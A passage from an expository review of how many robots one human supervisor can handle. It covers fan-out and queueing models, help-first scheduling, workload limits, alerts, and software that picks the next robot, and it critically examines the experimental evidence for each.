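which is the fan-out formula.

*Bounds on Performance*, a textbook chapter on computer systems, derives both lines for users at terminals who share a processor, and recommends them for quick estimates by hand early in planning. In its case study, an insurance company was considering a cheaper computer for its branch offices. The lines showed that the cheaper computer would be slower than the company's existing machines once about fifteen or more terminals were in use.

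Both lines overestimate output because they ignore the time robots spend waiting while the operator helps others. The gap is widest where the lines cross, which is at the number of robots the fan-out formula recommends. In the example, that number is ten, and the lines give 9.0 working robots while the model gives 7.5. With three robots, the rising line gives 2.7 and the model gives 2.6. With twenty, the flat line and the model both give 9.0, after rounding.

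Sztrik finds the same crossing point in a graph of response time and calls it the saturation number, a term from Leonard Kleinrock's textbook on queues. It is the largest number of customers that could avoid interfering with each other if every job and every gap between jobs lasted exactly its average time.

### Is fan-out an upper or a lower bound?

Researchers have disagreed about whether fan-out is above or below the true limit on team size. Crandall and colleagues presented it as the most robots one person can handle, and Perkins and colleagues treat a version of it as an upper bound that supervisors seldom reach. Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, concluded that it is "actually a lower bound" on the maximum team size in any practical situation. Mau and Dolan (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control*,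 made the same claim.

They count different things. Mau wanted larger teams because more robots might get more work done without taking more of the supervisor's time. By that standard, a team is too large only when another robot adds nothing. If all the times were fixed, ten of the example robots would fill the supervisor's day, and an eleventh would add nothing. With random times, the supervisor of ten robots is free 17% of the time. An eleventh robot uses some of that free time and raises the average number of working robots by about 0.4, while a twentieth raises it by less than 0.01. The largest useful team therefore has more than ten robots, and fan-out is a lower bound on its size.

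If no robot should have to wait, the opposite holds, and fan-out is an upper bound. A fleet of ten could avoid waiting only if the robots were perfectly regular. With random times, even a fleet of two has a mean wait of about 6 seconds. Both claims about fan-out are correct for their own purposes, but neither determines how many robots can get help before a deadline, which for the example fleet may be anything from one to thirteen or more.

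The formula has also served as a minimum. Mandlekar, Garrett and colleagues (2023), in *Human-In-The-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning*, built a system to collect training data for robot arms. A planning program moves each arm through the easy parts of a task, and a person steers it by smartphone through the difficult parts, such as inserting a pod into a coffee machine. Arms that are ready for the person join a queue. The researchers wanted to keep the person busy, so they required the other robots to produce requests at least as fast as one person can deal with them:

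*N ≥ 1 + (the person's rate of finishing jobs) / (one robot's rate of producing them)*.

For the example fleet, this again gives ten robots. The estimate uses average rates, so it doesn't account for the 17% of the time when no request is waiting. Keeping the supervisor busy 98% of the time would take about fifteen robots.

In the study, 15 people used the system for 10 minutes on each of three tasks, with six simulated robots running at once. Depending on the task, participants collected about 2 to 4.5 times as many demonstrations as with a conventional system in which they steered the arm throughout. A long queue suited this purpose because a simulated arm can wait without harming anyone.

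### Helping the quick cases first

The figures for the example fleet assume that the supervisor helps robots in the order they stop. Mau and Dolan asked whether a different order would let one person help more robots. For example, two robots might stop at the same time, one needing 10 minutes of help and the other 5. If the supervisor starts with the robot that needs 10 minutes, the two are out of action for 10 and 15 minutes, a total of 25. Starting with the other robot cuts the total to 20.

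It is harder to decide when a quick case comes up while the supervisor is already working on a slow one. Mau and Dolan assumed that an abandoned job has to start again from the beginning, as it might if a robot were collecting a soil sample. Suppose that the current job takes *a₁* minutes in all, and that a new request, which needs *a₂* minutes, comes *d* minutes after the job began. Finishing the current job first gives a total downtime of *2a₁ + a₂ − d*, and switching gives *a₁ + 2a₂ + d*. Switching is therefore better only if

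*a₂ + 2d < a₁*.

A 7-minute problem that comes up 2 minutes into a 10-minute job should wait, because 7 + 4 is more than 10. When several robots are waiting for the supervisor to finish, the rule puts the shortest job first.

To test the rule, they simulated 25 robots, each of which asked for help at a random moment within 180 units of time. They counted how many robots the supervisor finished helping within those 180 units, and compared the count with the neglect time divided by the average interaction time:

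| Help times | Neglect time / interaction time | First come, first served | Mau and Dolan's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All close to 15 | 12.0 | 10.88 | 11.55 |
| About 5, 25 or 45 | 7.2 | 6.60 | 11.06 |
| About 5, 45 or 85 | 4.0 | 3.65 | 8.40 |
| About 5, 85 or 165 | 2.1 | 1.78 | 6.51 |

When help times varied widely, the rule let the supervisor help far more robots than expected from the average. In the last row, it more than tripled the number. This was because the supervisor helped with the quick cases, and most of the 25 robots were still waiting or had not yet asked for help when the time ran out. Mau and Dolan acknowledged that long jobs may wait a very long time if the queue is full. In Mau's later simulation, robots surveying an area covered ground much faster under the rule than when the supervisor helped them in order.

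The 2006 paper also reports that the rule reduced downtime by as much as 54% compared with first come, first served when help times varied. It reports a reduction of about 30% even when help times were almost identical. That result is harder to explain, because changing the order of equally long jobs does not change their total downtime.

The rule needs good estimates of how long each problem will take, and it treats all problems as equally important. A robot that has fallen across a pavement may urgently need ten minutes of help, but under the rule it would wait while the supervisor dealt with a series of one-minute problems. A supervisor who follows the rule also lets whoever wrote it decide which robot waits.

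### Requests with a common cause

The model treats each stop as independent of the others. In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction*, Raeissi and Farinelli (2018) simulated a fleet of water-monitoring boats and similarly assumed that two boats were very unlikely to need the operator at exactly the same time. This is reasonable for flat batteries, but less so for a strong current or a lost radio connection, which can affect several boats at once. A power cut that puts out traffic lights, as one did in San Francisco, can make many driverless cars send requests for help within minutes, and sharing the queue among a team of supervisors does not prevent this surge.

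If a common cause stops all ten example robots together, the first gets help immediately and the last waits for nine jobs to finish. The mean wait rises from 2.0 to 4.5 minutes, and the share of robots waiting more than 2 minutes rises from 39% to 70%. A smaller fleet of three robots normally meets the 2-minute standard, with 3% of requests late, but the expected share of late requests rises to 18% when all three stop together.

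An engineer who records only how often each robot stops will get the same average whether the stops are spread through the day or happen all at once. *Bounds on Performance* shows that when the number of customers is unlimited and they arrive in large enough groups, response times can exceed any bound, however low the average arrival rate. In a fixed fleet of *N* robots, however, no robot can have more than *N − 1* others ahead of it, so the mean wait cannot exceed *(N − 1) × IT*. For ten of the example robots, that limit is 9 minutes, and for three it is 2. Where one cause is likely to stop several robots at once, this is a reason to keep fleets small even if the robots seldom stop.

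To include common causes in the model, an engineer would have to estimate how often they occur and how many robots each one stops. A short trial will probably miss them, because a fleet can run for months with only independent stops before a storm or a network failure stops many robots at once.

### Very uneven help times

Exponential help times already vary a good deal, but real ones may vary more. Suppose that 95% of problems in the example fleet take half a minute and the other 5% take ten and a half minutes. The mean is still 1 minute, so fan-out is still ten. A more general version of the queueing model, which accepts any distribution of help times, gives these mean waits:

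| Help times, all with a mean of 1 minute | Mean wait, 5 robots | Mean wait, 10 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Always exactly 1 minute | 0.3 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Exponential | 0.5 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Half a minute, or rarely ten and a half | 1.1 minutes | 3.0 minutes |

With five robots, the mean wait more than triples from the top row to the bottom, while the supervisor's utilisation stays between 45% and 49%. Long problems cause most of the increase, because if the other four robots are working when one begins, on average nearly three of them will stop before the supervisor is free again.

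Sztrik found the same pattern in calculations for five machines. The most uneven repair times led to longer waits and slightly lower utilisation than more regular ones. The differences in waiting disappeared under heavy load, when the repairer is nearly always busy and a stopped machine waits a long time in any case. Uneven help times therefore matter most in lightly loaded fleets, which an employer might choose to meet a strict deadline.

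The pattern of neglect times seems to matter less. Sztrik (1985) allowed machines' running times to follow any distribution, kept repair times exponential, and found results similar in most important respects to those of the basic model. A fleet manager with limited time for measurement would probably learn more from records of the longest interventions than from a detailed study of how long robots run between stops.

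### Robots that cannot wait safely

In the basic model, a stopped robot loses only working time while it waits, but factories have long had machines for which waiting does more harm. *Calculation of the Steady State Waiting Time Distribution*, by Gurevich, Hadad and Keren, extends the model to cases in which service must be complete within a set time of the request, because a longer delay spoils the product. The mean wait is of little use in these cases, because a fleet could have an excellent average and still spoil a product every time two requests overlapped.

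Raeissi and Farinelli let their simulated boats decide whether to join the queue or continue without help. A boat that continued without help failed with probability 0.9 if its battery needed recharging, 0.4 if it was crossing a dangerous area and 0.2 if it was about to lose its connection. A failed boat then took more of the operator's time than one that had received help earlier.

That extra time makes the basic model's figures too optimistic for any robot whose condition gets worse while it waits, such as a drone that uses up its battery as it circles. Suppose that a robot that waits more than 2 minutes needs 3 minutes of help instead of 1. With ten robots, 39% of requests initially wait that long, so the mean help time rises from 1 minute to about 1.8, and fan-out falls from ten to six. The longer jobs then make more robots wait past 2 minutes, and those robots also need longer help.

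## How do overload, boredom and missed problems lower the number?

The basic queueing model assumes that the supervisor takes up each request as soon as the previous job ends and always works at the same speed. In practice, a supervisor may miss a stopped robot while looking at another part of the screen. People also need time to recall what a robot was doing before they can help it, and they may slow down or make more mistakes under pressure. With too little to do, they may stop paying attention or start correcting robots that would have managed alone. Fleet size therefore affects how long robots run between interventions and how quickly the supervisor notices a problem, although the models treat both as fixed.

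### Adding wait time to the formula

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, the journal version of their paper on waiting, corrected the fan-out formula by adding wait time, *WT*, to the interaction time:

*fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1*.

Part of a vehicle's wait time is queueing, when the supervisor is busy with another vehicle. The rest is the time before the supervisor notices that the vehicle needs help. Cummings and Mitchell attribute this second delay to a loss of situation awareness, the human factors term for a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People can lose it when too many things compete for their attention, or when they are bored or complacent.

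Suppose the robots in the example fleet no longer signal when they stop, and the supervisor takes 2 minutes on average to notice. Even if no robot has to queue, fan-out falls from ten to 9 / (1 + 2) + 1, or four.

A robot that waits unnoticed takes up none of the supervisor's time. Each of the four robots needs 1 minute of help in every 12-minute cycle, so together they keep the supervisor busy for only a third of the time, and a fifth robot would still add to the work done. Cummings and Mitchell count the wait as interaction because they think the supervisor should have spent that time helping. They present the corrected figure as a more conservative upper limit rather than an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person can control.

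The wait time also depends on the size of the fleet. If the example robots do signal, the mean wait in a fleet of five is about half a minute, and the corrected formula gives a limit of 6.9 robots. In a fleet of ten, the mean wait is 2 minutes and the limit is four. The limit matches the size of the measured fleet only at about six robots. An engineer who measures wait times in a small trial will therefore get too high a limit for a large fleet, even if every measurement is accurate.

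### An experiment with four simulated aircraft

Cummings and Mitchell tested their idea on 12 people, most of them officer cadets or serving military personnel. Nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones in service. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each participant supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew their planned routes by themselves, but the participant had to change the plans when something unexpected happened, such as a new threat on the route, and answer occasional questions from a simulated commander. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so a mission lasting hours fitted into 30 minutes.

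Everyone completed an easier session with 7 events that required replanning and a harder one with 13. What differed between participants was the display, with three people assigned to each of four versions:

| Decision support | What the participant had |
|---|---|
| Manual | A table of targets and arrival times, with the next expected action |
| Passive | The same information as a colour-coded timeline |
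| Active | The timeline, with busy periods highlighted and suggestions for avoiding them |
| Superactive | The timeline, with the computer arming and firing weapons unless the participant objected within 30 seconds |

The superactive version is an example of management by exception. It automated the routine actions, but the participant still had to judge whether each attack was appropriate and make sure the drones reached the right targets on time.

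Interaction averaged 81.5 seconds, queueing 35.0 seconds and unnoticed problems 263.7 seconds. It is unclear from the paper whether these figures are for single incidents or whole sessions, so the proportions are more informative than the lengths. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the total in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. In typical cases, a drone kept circling because the participant had forgotten to fire at its target, or flew into a threat area and the participant did not try to redirect it.

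The researchers could not directly observe whether someone had noticed a problem, so they recorded it as unnoticed when a drone needed attention and the participant was doing nothing. A participant who was silently working out an answer might therefore have counted as unaware, which would make the 263.7 seconds too high. The software also couldn't separate out the time people needed to reorient after switching from one drone to another, so the interaction time includes it.

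With the data from the harder session, the corrected formula gave a capacity 36% to 67% lower than the original, depending on the display. The reduction was smallest for management by exception. Automating routine actions should leave a supervisor with fewer jobs and shorter queues, but someone still has to notice when the plan no longer fits the situation. These percentages compare the results of two formulas. Every participant supervised four drones, so the experiment did not show how many one person could have supervised.

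### Why the scheduling aid backfired

In the harder session, people with the active display lost more time to queueing than those with the plain timeline or with management by exception, and about as much as those with the table. Cummings and Mitchell had expected the active display to shorten queues, because it warned people of busy periods in time to avoid them.

The cause was a button for requesting a later deadline at a target. The software recommended such requests to spread out the work, and they were much more likely to succeed if made well in advance. But each recommendation dealt with only one busy period, and moving a deadline could create a later conflict, which the display then highlighted. Whenever participants had no specific task, they kept trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of the drones. Several long queues formed late in the session, when a number of difficult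 changes of plan came together.

The aid had turned the participants' free time into work. In a queueing model, free time is spare capacity that the server can use as soon as a request arrives. But the participants needed some of their free time to check the drones for problems, and a model that counts only requests and repairs omits this task.

The effect of workload is fairly well supported, because the same 12 people did both sessions, and both queueing and unnoticed time were clearly longer with 13 events than with 7. The comparisons between displays are weaker, because only three people used each display and one unusually anxious or absent-minded participant could have changed the result. The overall effect of the display on unnoticed time was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.144). Within the harder session, the difference between the active and superactive displays was barely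 significant (*p* = 0.046), and it was one of six possible pairwise comparisons. Cummings and Mitchell warn that the small number of participants limits how far the results generalise. The results for the scheduling aid are good evidence that such a failure can happen, and the account of how it happened is plausible, but the 36% and 67% figures can't be assumed to hold for another fleet.

### Does the corrected formula predict better?

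In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), twelve people supervised teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots in an unmapped maze. They had eight minutes to collect as many objects as possible and get every robot out before the maze "blew up". To pick up an object, the participant had to find a named city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for examining a camera image. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

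The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots, then levelled off. Teams of six or eight also lost more robots than teams of two or four, because people misjudged how long it would take to bring the robots out or sent too many into the maze near the end. Crandall and Cummings concluded that the best team had between four and six robots, depending on how much a robot was worth compared with an object. The best team is therefore smaller when robots are expensive, even if the supervisor's abilities are the same.

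They then tried to predict this limit from measurements on a team of a single size, but the original formula failed because its prediction rose almost in step with the number of robots in the team. Measurements on small teams gave too low a limit, and only those on teams of six or eight gave one between four and six. This happened because neglect time depended on how people managed the robots, which changed with team size. People with two robots had time to spare and micro-managed, changing a robot's route whenever it seemed to behave oddly, which cut short the time it worked alone. People with eight left the robots alone for longer and sent them further into the maze. Interaction time hardly changed, differing by just over 2 seconds between the smallest teams and the largest.

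The corrected formula gave similar answers with data from each team, because larger teams had both longer neglect times and longer waits, and these largely cancelled out. The answers were too low, as one would expect from a formula that counts waiting as if it occupied the supervisor. Crandall and colleagues' 2005 method also tended to give low answers. It predicted three robots with data from three of the team sizes and five with data from the fourth.

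Crandall and Cummings had more success with a simulation that used the full distribution of measured times and modelled which robot people chose to help and how long they took to choose. It reproduced the rise and levelling-off in objects collected, though its predictions were slightly low. They were less accurate for teams very different in size from the measured team, especially when the measured team had only two robots. People choose differently when they have more robots to choose from, and the researchers estimated that they picked the right one less often as the team grew.

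A pilot project with two or three robots per supervisor may therefore mislead a company about how hard a fleet of eight would be to run. Supervisors in the pilot will interrupt their robots more often than busier supervisors would, which makes the larger fleet look harder to run than it is. They will also seldom face competing requests or overlook a robot, so the company may expect shorter waits than it would get with eight.

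### How firm is the 70% rule?

Many engineers use a simpler guide of keeping the supervisor busy no more than about 70% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse above that level. Lee, Kolling and Lewis (2011), in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization*, trace the figure to three sources. In 1978 Schmidt used a queueing model and simulations of air traffic control, and found that delays rose rapidly as controllers' utilisation went from 65% to 75%. Cummings and Guerlain reported in 2007 that people redirecting cruise missiles did much worse above 70%. Cummings and colleagues found the effect again in 2010 among people working with planning software to control several drones.

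Lee and colleagues call these findings robust, but the evidence is thinner than three studies suggest. Two of them share a lead author, and a rapid rise in delay does not by itself show that people get worse. Delays rise in any busy queue, even if the server is a machine. With random arrivals from an unlimited source and exponential help times averaging 1 minute, the mean wait is

*W = U / (1 − U)* minutes,

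where *U* is the utilisation. The wait is 1 minute at 50%, 1.9 minutes at 65%, 3 minutes at 75% and 9 minutes at 90%. The curve gets steadily steeper and has no special point at 70%. To show that the supervisor has deteriorated, a study has to find slower work, more errors or more missed problems than the queue alone would produce.

In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) made a simulation more accurate by including the time vehicles wait because of lapses in the supervisor's attention. They based this on an experiment in which higher utilisation went with longer waits. The result supports keeping a supervisor's workload down, but not any particular percentage limit on utilisation.

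Lee and colleagues measured errors directly by having 28 students set the speed of incoming aircraft on a simplified air traffic display, so that none would come too close to another. Work came in stretches of 75 to 240 seconds, each after a break of about 8 to 30 seconds. The researchers calculated utilisation from the start of each break, so it began low and climbed to about 90% by the end of the stretch. The probability of an error rose in a straight line, from about 28% at a utilisation of one third to about 36% at 90%, and the researchers reported no sudden change at 70%.

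This does not refute the rule. Every stretch of work ended at the same average utilisation of 90%, so the study did not compare people who were busy 60% of the time over a whole session with people who were busy 80% of it. High utilisation also always came late in a stretch, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the time since the last break. Errors did not build up from one stretch to the next, but no session lasted longer than 20 minutes, so the result is weak evidence about an eight-hour shift.

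The 70% figure is a reasonable warning level for designers, but a poor substitute for a limit on how long requests can wait. Seven of the example robots would keep their supervisor busy 64% of the time, which is below the warning level, but 18% of requests would still wait more than 2 minutes. With eight robots, the supervisor would be busy 71% of the time and 24% of requests would wait that long.

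### A queue whose server slows down

If people do slow down under load, the queue can behave in ways that the basic model rules out. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, describe the supervisor by a number *x* between 0 and 1 that represents recent utilisation. It changes according to

*dx/dt = (b − x) / τ*,

where *b* is 1 while the supervisor is working and 0 otherwise. The number therefore climbs towards 1 during work and falls towards 0 during rest. The constant *τ* sets how far back the memory reaches. With a large *τ*, an hour of hard work still affects the supervisor some time later, and with a small one, a short break is enough to recover. The time needed for a job, *S(x)*, depends on the value of *x* when the job starts.

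Suppose that a job takes 1 minute when the supervisor's recent utilisation is 80% or less, and that this time rises steadily to 2 minutes at 100%. Suppose also that recent utilisation is measured over a period much longer than a single job. A supervisor who works without a break ends up at 100% and completes 30 jobs an hour. One who rests for about 15 seconds after every job stays at about 80%, takes 1 minute per job, and completes about 48 an hour.

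Suppose 40 requests arrive every hour, which a rested supervisor can handle easily. If a bad half-hour leaves a backlog and the supervisor works through it without stopping, the pace drops to 30 an hour, and the backlog grows for as long as the supervisor keeps trying to clear it. Whether a supervisor can handle a given rate of requests therefore depends on what has happened recently.

Savla and Frazzoli prevent this with a switch at the entrance to the queue. It releases the next task only when the supervisor is free and *x* is below a fixed threshold, 0.8 in this example. The switch rejects no tasks, but some wait while the supervisor recovers. As long as there is a backlog, every task starts with *x* at the threshold, so the supervisor completes 48 tasks an hour and the backlog shrinks by about 8 an hour.

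The best threshold is the starting value of *x* that gives the shortest cycle, in which a supervisor starts a job, finishes it, and rests until *x* falls back to where it started. This value is somewhere in the middle, because a high starting value makes the work slow and a low one requires a long rest. Savla and Frazzoli prove that no other way of timing the tasks is faster over many jobs, because any series of *n* jobs that begins and ends with the same *x* takes at least *n* times the shortest cycle. The threshold rule achieves that minimum, so it keeps the queue from growing without limit at the highest arrival rate that any such rule can handle.

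The proof assumes that identical tasks arrive at regular intervals and that *S(x)* is a convex curve, one that bends upwards everywhere. The shape comes from the Yerkes–Dodson law, an old generalisation in psychology that performance improves with mental arousal up to a point and then declines. Savla and Frazzoli mention an earlier experiment of theirs in which the curve was U-shaped, with slow work at both low and high utilisation. But one experiment doesn't establish the curve for other people and tasks, and the value of the threshold depends entirely on the curve. If continuous work in the example raised the time for a job only from 1 minute to 1.2, the supervisor would complete 50 jobs an hour without rests and 48 with them. A threshold below 100% is therefore justified only if performance falls steeply at high utilisation.

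A stable queue doesn't guarantee timely help either, since some robots wait while the supervisor rests. In a fixed fleet the queue cannot grow forever, but the fleet can get stuck with many robots waiting. If fatigue raised the help time from 1 minute to 2, ten of the example robots would keep the supervisor busy 99% of the time instead of 83%, leaving almost no time to recover. An average of fewer than five robots would be working, down from more than seven.

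### Too little to do

A smaller fleet avoids overload but can leave the supervisor with too little to do. The National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997), a report on air traffic control, states that safety depends on the whole range of workload, from low to high. MIT News described a simulation in which people supervised four drones in four-hour shifts with little to do, while researchers filmed them to see when they turned away from the screen. The person who paid the most attention scored highest. One person's score is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that a supervisor with few tasks has to make an effort to stay alert.

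Bogg and Birrell (2025) of Coventry University argue in *Overloaded, Underloaded or in Control* that earlier estimates range from 2 to 12 vehicles partly because they mix watching vehicles with helping them. Their study separated the two tasks. The 24 participants watched simulated automated vehicles driving around Coventry, decided which ones needed help, and handed those to a separate remote operator. Each participant watched fleets of three, five, seven and nine vehicles for 15 minutes each. About once every 10 minutes, each vehicle got into a situation designed to prompt a call for help, and it also made many ordinary stops.

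Situation awareness was best with five vehicles, and monitoring was best with five to seven. Participants could handle nine for a while without a significant loss of performance. With three, they tended to micro-manage, mistaking ordinary situations for ones that needed a person and handing over vehicles unnecessarily. But the university's press release, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), says performance "dropped considerably" with nine. With 24 participants, a noticeable drop could still be statistically insignificant, so it is safer to conclude that five is manageable under these conditions and nine is uncertain.

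Five is also a limit for watching only. The best team size in the maze experiment was similar, at four to six robots, but there the same person solved the problems too. If the Coventry participants had had to get each stopped vehicle moving again, they would have had less time to watch the others, and five might have been too many.

*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), a second paper on the experiment, examines what prompted unnecessary interventions. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely people were to intervene, whether or not it needed help. More than half of the unnecessary interventions came while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average. Bogg and Birrell attribute this to a bias towards action, in which stepping in feels more responsible than waiting. A simpler explanation is that participants could not see the passengers, so they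 had more reason to suspect a fault the longer the vehicle stood still. Several participants asked for a camera inside the vehicle or for updates during such stops.

Unnecessary interventions take up time that another vehicle may need. They also lead a company that counts handovers to conclude that its vehicles need more help than they do.

These findings create a problem for any employer with a strict deadline. If 95% of requests must be taken up within 2 minutes, one person can supervise at most three of the example robots, but this limit assumes that the supervisor notices every stop at once. Someone with so little to do may be slow to notice. If noticing takes 1 minute on average, with the same exponential spread as the help times, 14% of stops go unnoticed for more than 2 minutes, and the supervisor would miss the standard even with a single robot. To meet it with one robot, the supervisor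 would have to notice stops within about 40 seconds on average. Making the fleet smaller shortens the queue, but it doesn't shorten the time a stopped robot goes unnoticed and may even lengthen it.

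## Can alerts, scheduling or group commands raise the number?

An alert can shorten the part of the wait time before the supervisor notices that a robot has stopped. Robots that sometimes deal with a problem alone send fewer requests. Software that picks the next robot saves the supervisor the time it takes to choose, and a command to a whole group spreads one interaction over many robots. In the models, each remedy changes only one quantity, but in experiments people often respond in ways that change the others too.

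### Alerts

In the example fleet, a signal that the supervisor notices at once would raise the corrected fan-out from four robots back to ten, provided no robot has to queue.

Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues tested alerts on novices, most of them students, in *Show Me What's Wrong* (2024). Each of the 21 people whose data they analysed supervised three or six simulated robots for two and a half minutes at a time, with warnings in half of the runs. Every 5 seconds, one robot began to drift off its planned path. If the participant did not redirect it within 6 seconds, it corrected itself or stopped. Participants could always see the drift on a map, and the warnings appeared in a list beside it.

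With six robots, the warnings cut the average reaction time by about 2 seconds, a large saving when only 6 seconds are available. The median number of stopped robots fell from two to zero. With three robots, the warnings saved about 1 second and the number of stops did not change significantly. People with warnings reacted about as fast with six robots as with three.

That does not mean they could have supervised twice as many robots of the same kind. One robot drifted every 5 seconds whatever the size of the team, so each robot in a team of six went wrong half as often as each robot in a team of three. People with the larger team had more robots to check but the same number of problems to solve. The experiment is good evidence that alerts reduce the effort of searching, but it did not test what happens when more robots are queuing for help.

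The alerts also changed where people looked. More than half of the participants said that with warnings, they used the map mainly to steer robots back. One went from warning to warning and lost track of the other robots. A supervisor who works this way depends on each robot to detect its own failure, and may never look at one that wrongly reports that it is working. About four in five participants said they tried to redirect drifting robots without waiting to see whether the robots would recover on their own. Faster alerts can therefore create work for a supervisor who doesn't trust the robots.

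### Robots that decide whether to ask

If every robot with a problem sends a request, the supervisor of a large fleet may get more requests than one person can answer. One remedy is to let some robots take their chances. Queueing theorists say that a customer "balks" on deciding not to join a queue. In a model that Naor published in 1969, which Raeissi and Farinelli adapted for robots, a customer who finds *n* others in the system joins if

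*R − n × C × IT ≥ 0*,

where *R* is the value of getting help, *C* is the cost of each minute of waiting and *IT* is the mean interaction time. If help for one of the example robots is worth 3 minutes of waiting, the robot joins when up to three others are ahead of it and otherwise balks.

This rule leaves out the consequences of a failure after balking, so Raeissi and Farinelli had their simulated water-monitoring boats learn by trial and error when to join the queue. Each boat's choice depended on the queue's length, its type of problem and the number of places it still had to visit. A boat received a reward of 1 for getting help, minus an amount for the time spent waiting and being helped. The reward was 0.3 for getting through alone, and there was a penalty for failing.

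After more than 4,000 training runs, the researchers tested five boats in 30 simulated missions. The boats were idle for up to 68% less time than boats that always joined the queue and got help in order of arrival. Boats given the length of the queue waited 40% less on average than boats that learned without it.

The conditions favoured balking. Problems arose almost as fast as the operator could solve them, so removing even a few requests shortened the queue considerably. The operator was also simulated and spent no time checking on boats that had not asked for help. Raeissi and Farinelli accepted some failures because a failure in their simulation only wasted time.

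Even where a failure wastes only time, balking can take up more of the supervisor's time than it saves. Suppose that a request takes 1 minute of help, and that a robot that tries alone and fails needs 3 minutes. Balking then saves the supervisor time on average only if the probability of failure is below one third. If that probability is 20%, and the example robots always try alone and lose no time when they succeed, each robot works for 45 minutes on average between failures. Fan-out rises from 10 to 45 / 3 + 1, or 16.

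Timely-response capacity, however, falls from three robots to two if 95% of requests must wait no more than 2 minutes. With three robots, the share of requests that wait longer than that rises from 3.2% to 6.7%, because each job now takes three times as long. Late requests still become rarer, from more than one every two hours to about one every four, because the robots ask much less often. But each late request now comes from a robot that has already failed without reporting the original problem, so the supervisor had no chance to prevent the failure.

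### Software that chooses the next robot

In Mau and Dolan's simulations, one supervisor could help many more robots by handling the quick cases first. The simulations assumed that a person loses no time switching to whichever robot the software selects. Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested this assumption in two experiments, reported in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*. Participants used simulated robots to search an office building for victims. When a robot broke down, they had to steer it to its next waypoint, where it could continue by itself.

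In the first experiment, 30 people supervised six robots for 15 minutes with each of three displays. One had no alarms, one listed every robot in trouble, and one showed alarms one at a time in order of arrival, holding back the next until the participant had dealt with the current one. The two alarm displays should have worked equally well, because all the breakdowns were equally hard to fix and the order should not have mattered. With all the alarms in view, robots spent a total of 933 seconds broken down before the participant selected them, compared with 1,210 seconds without alarms. With single alarms the total was 1,120 seconds, not significantly better than with no alarms. Participants found about the same number of victims with all three displays.

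The second experiment had eight robots and breakdowns that took different amounts of time to fix. Another 30 people used the full list of alarms, single alarms in order of arrival, and single alarms for whichever robot would be quickest to fix. Scheduling theory predicted that the quickest-fix alarms would work best.

| Average per session | All alarms shown | Quickest repair first | Order of arrival |
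|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns resolved | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims on camera but missed | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| False reports of victims | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

People resolved no more breakdowns with the quickest-first display, which showed one alarm at a time, than when they could see every alarm and choose for themselves. The theory had predicted that they would resolve more. But those who chose for themselves missed more victims and reported more frustration, perhaps because choosing distracted them from the search.

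Lewis and colleagues offer two explanations for the shortfall. People may need extra time to make sense of a robot they did not choose, or they may ignore an alarm that conflicts with their own plans. Their experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A 2011 experiment by Crandall and colleagues supports the first. It used the same timed maze and scoring as Crandall and Cummings's earlier experiment. The researchers built a simulation from records of people supervising eight robots, then searched for the best set of priorities for each minute of the mission. They hoped to correct mistakes such as sending too many robots into the maze late in the mission and having to call them back with nothing. The simulation predicted that following the computed priorities would raise the average score by nearly three points.

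Twelve new people then supervised eight robots under three conditions: they chose robots freely, chose with the recommended robots highlighted, or pressed a "Next" button and the software chose for them. Scores did not differ significantly, though the average was lowest when the software chose. Interactions in that condition took 1.6 seconds longer than under free choice, which the researchers attribute partly to people needing time to understand the situation of a robot they had not picked. When the researchers put the longer times into the simulation, its predictions matched the results. The software's priorities may well have been better than people's own, but imposing them lengthened the interaction times used to calculate them.

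Small changes in equipment could also make the calculation inaccurate. A computer upgrade between the two studies made the mouse wheel more sensitive, which cut the average time for one visual search from 20 seconds to 15 and made the first predictions wrong. A company that updates its control software every few weeks would have to keep timing its supervisors for such a schedule to stay accurate.

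Eight of the 12 participants liked the "Next" button least, although people rated their workload lower with it. Eight preferred the highlighting, and some said it drew their attention to robots they would otherwise have missed. Crandall and colleagues concluded that software should guide supervisors rather than dictate to them. Their results are better evidence against dictating than for guiding, because the highlighting did not raise scores either. Like the scheduling aid that backfired in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, it advised people without making them more effective.

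### Learning which robot the supervisor would pick

Instead of computing an ideal order, software can copy the supervisor's own judgement and apply it to more robots than the supervisor can watch. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, recorded which of four robots a person chose to steer at each moment. They assumed that the person gives each robot *i* a score *sᵢ*, which depends only on that robot's situation, and chooses it with probability

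*e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))*.

A robot that scores one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to get the person's attention. The software learned the scores that best explained the recorded choices. With a larger team, it calculated every robot's score and gave the person control of the highest-scoring one.

The formula treats each choice as a comparison, because a person who helps robot A may also want to help robot B but not have time. This method agreed with a simulated user's true preference 79% of the time, compared with only 32% for a simpler method that counted every robot not chosen as one that did not need help.

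Twelve people then tried the system in a video game, where 12 robots each had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The team did significantly better when the software switched the person between robots than when the person chose. People also rated the task easier, at 4.5 out of 7 compared with 2.9. In a small demonstration with real robots, the software learned from one of the researchers driving two robots, and then improved the result with three.

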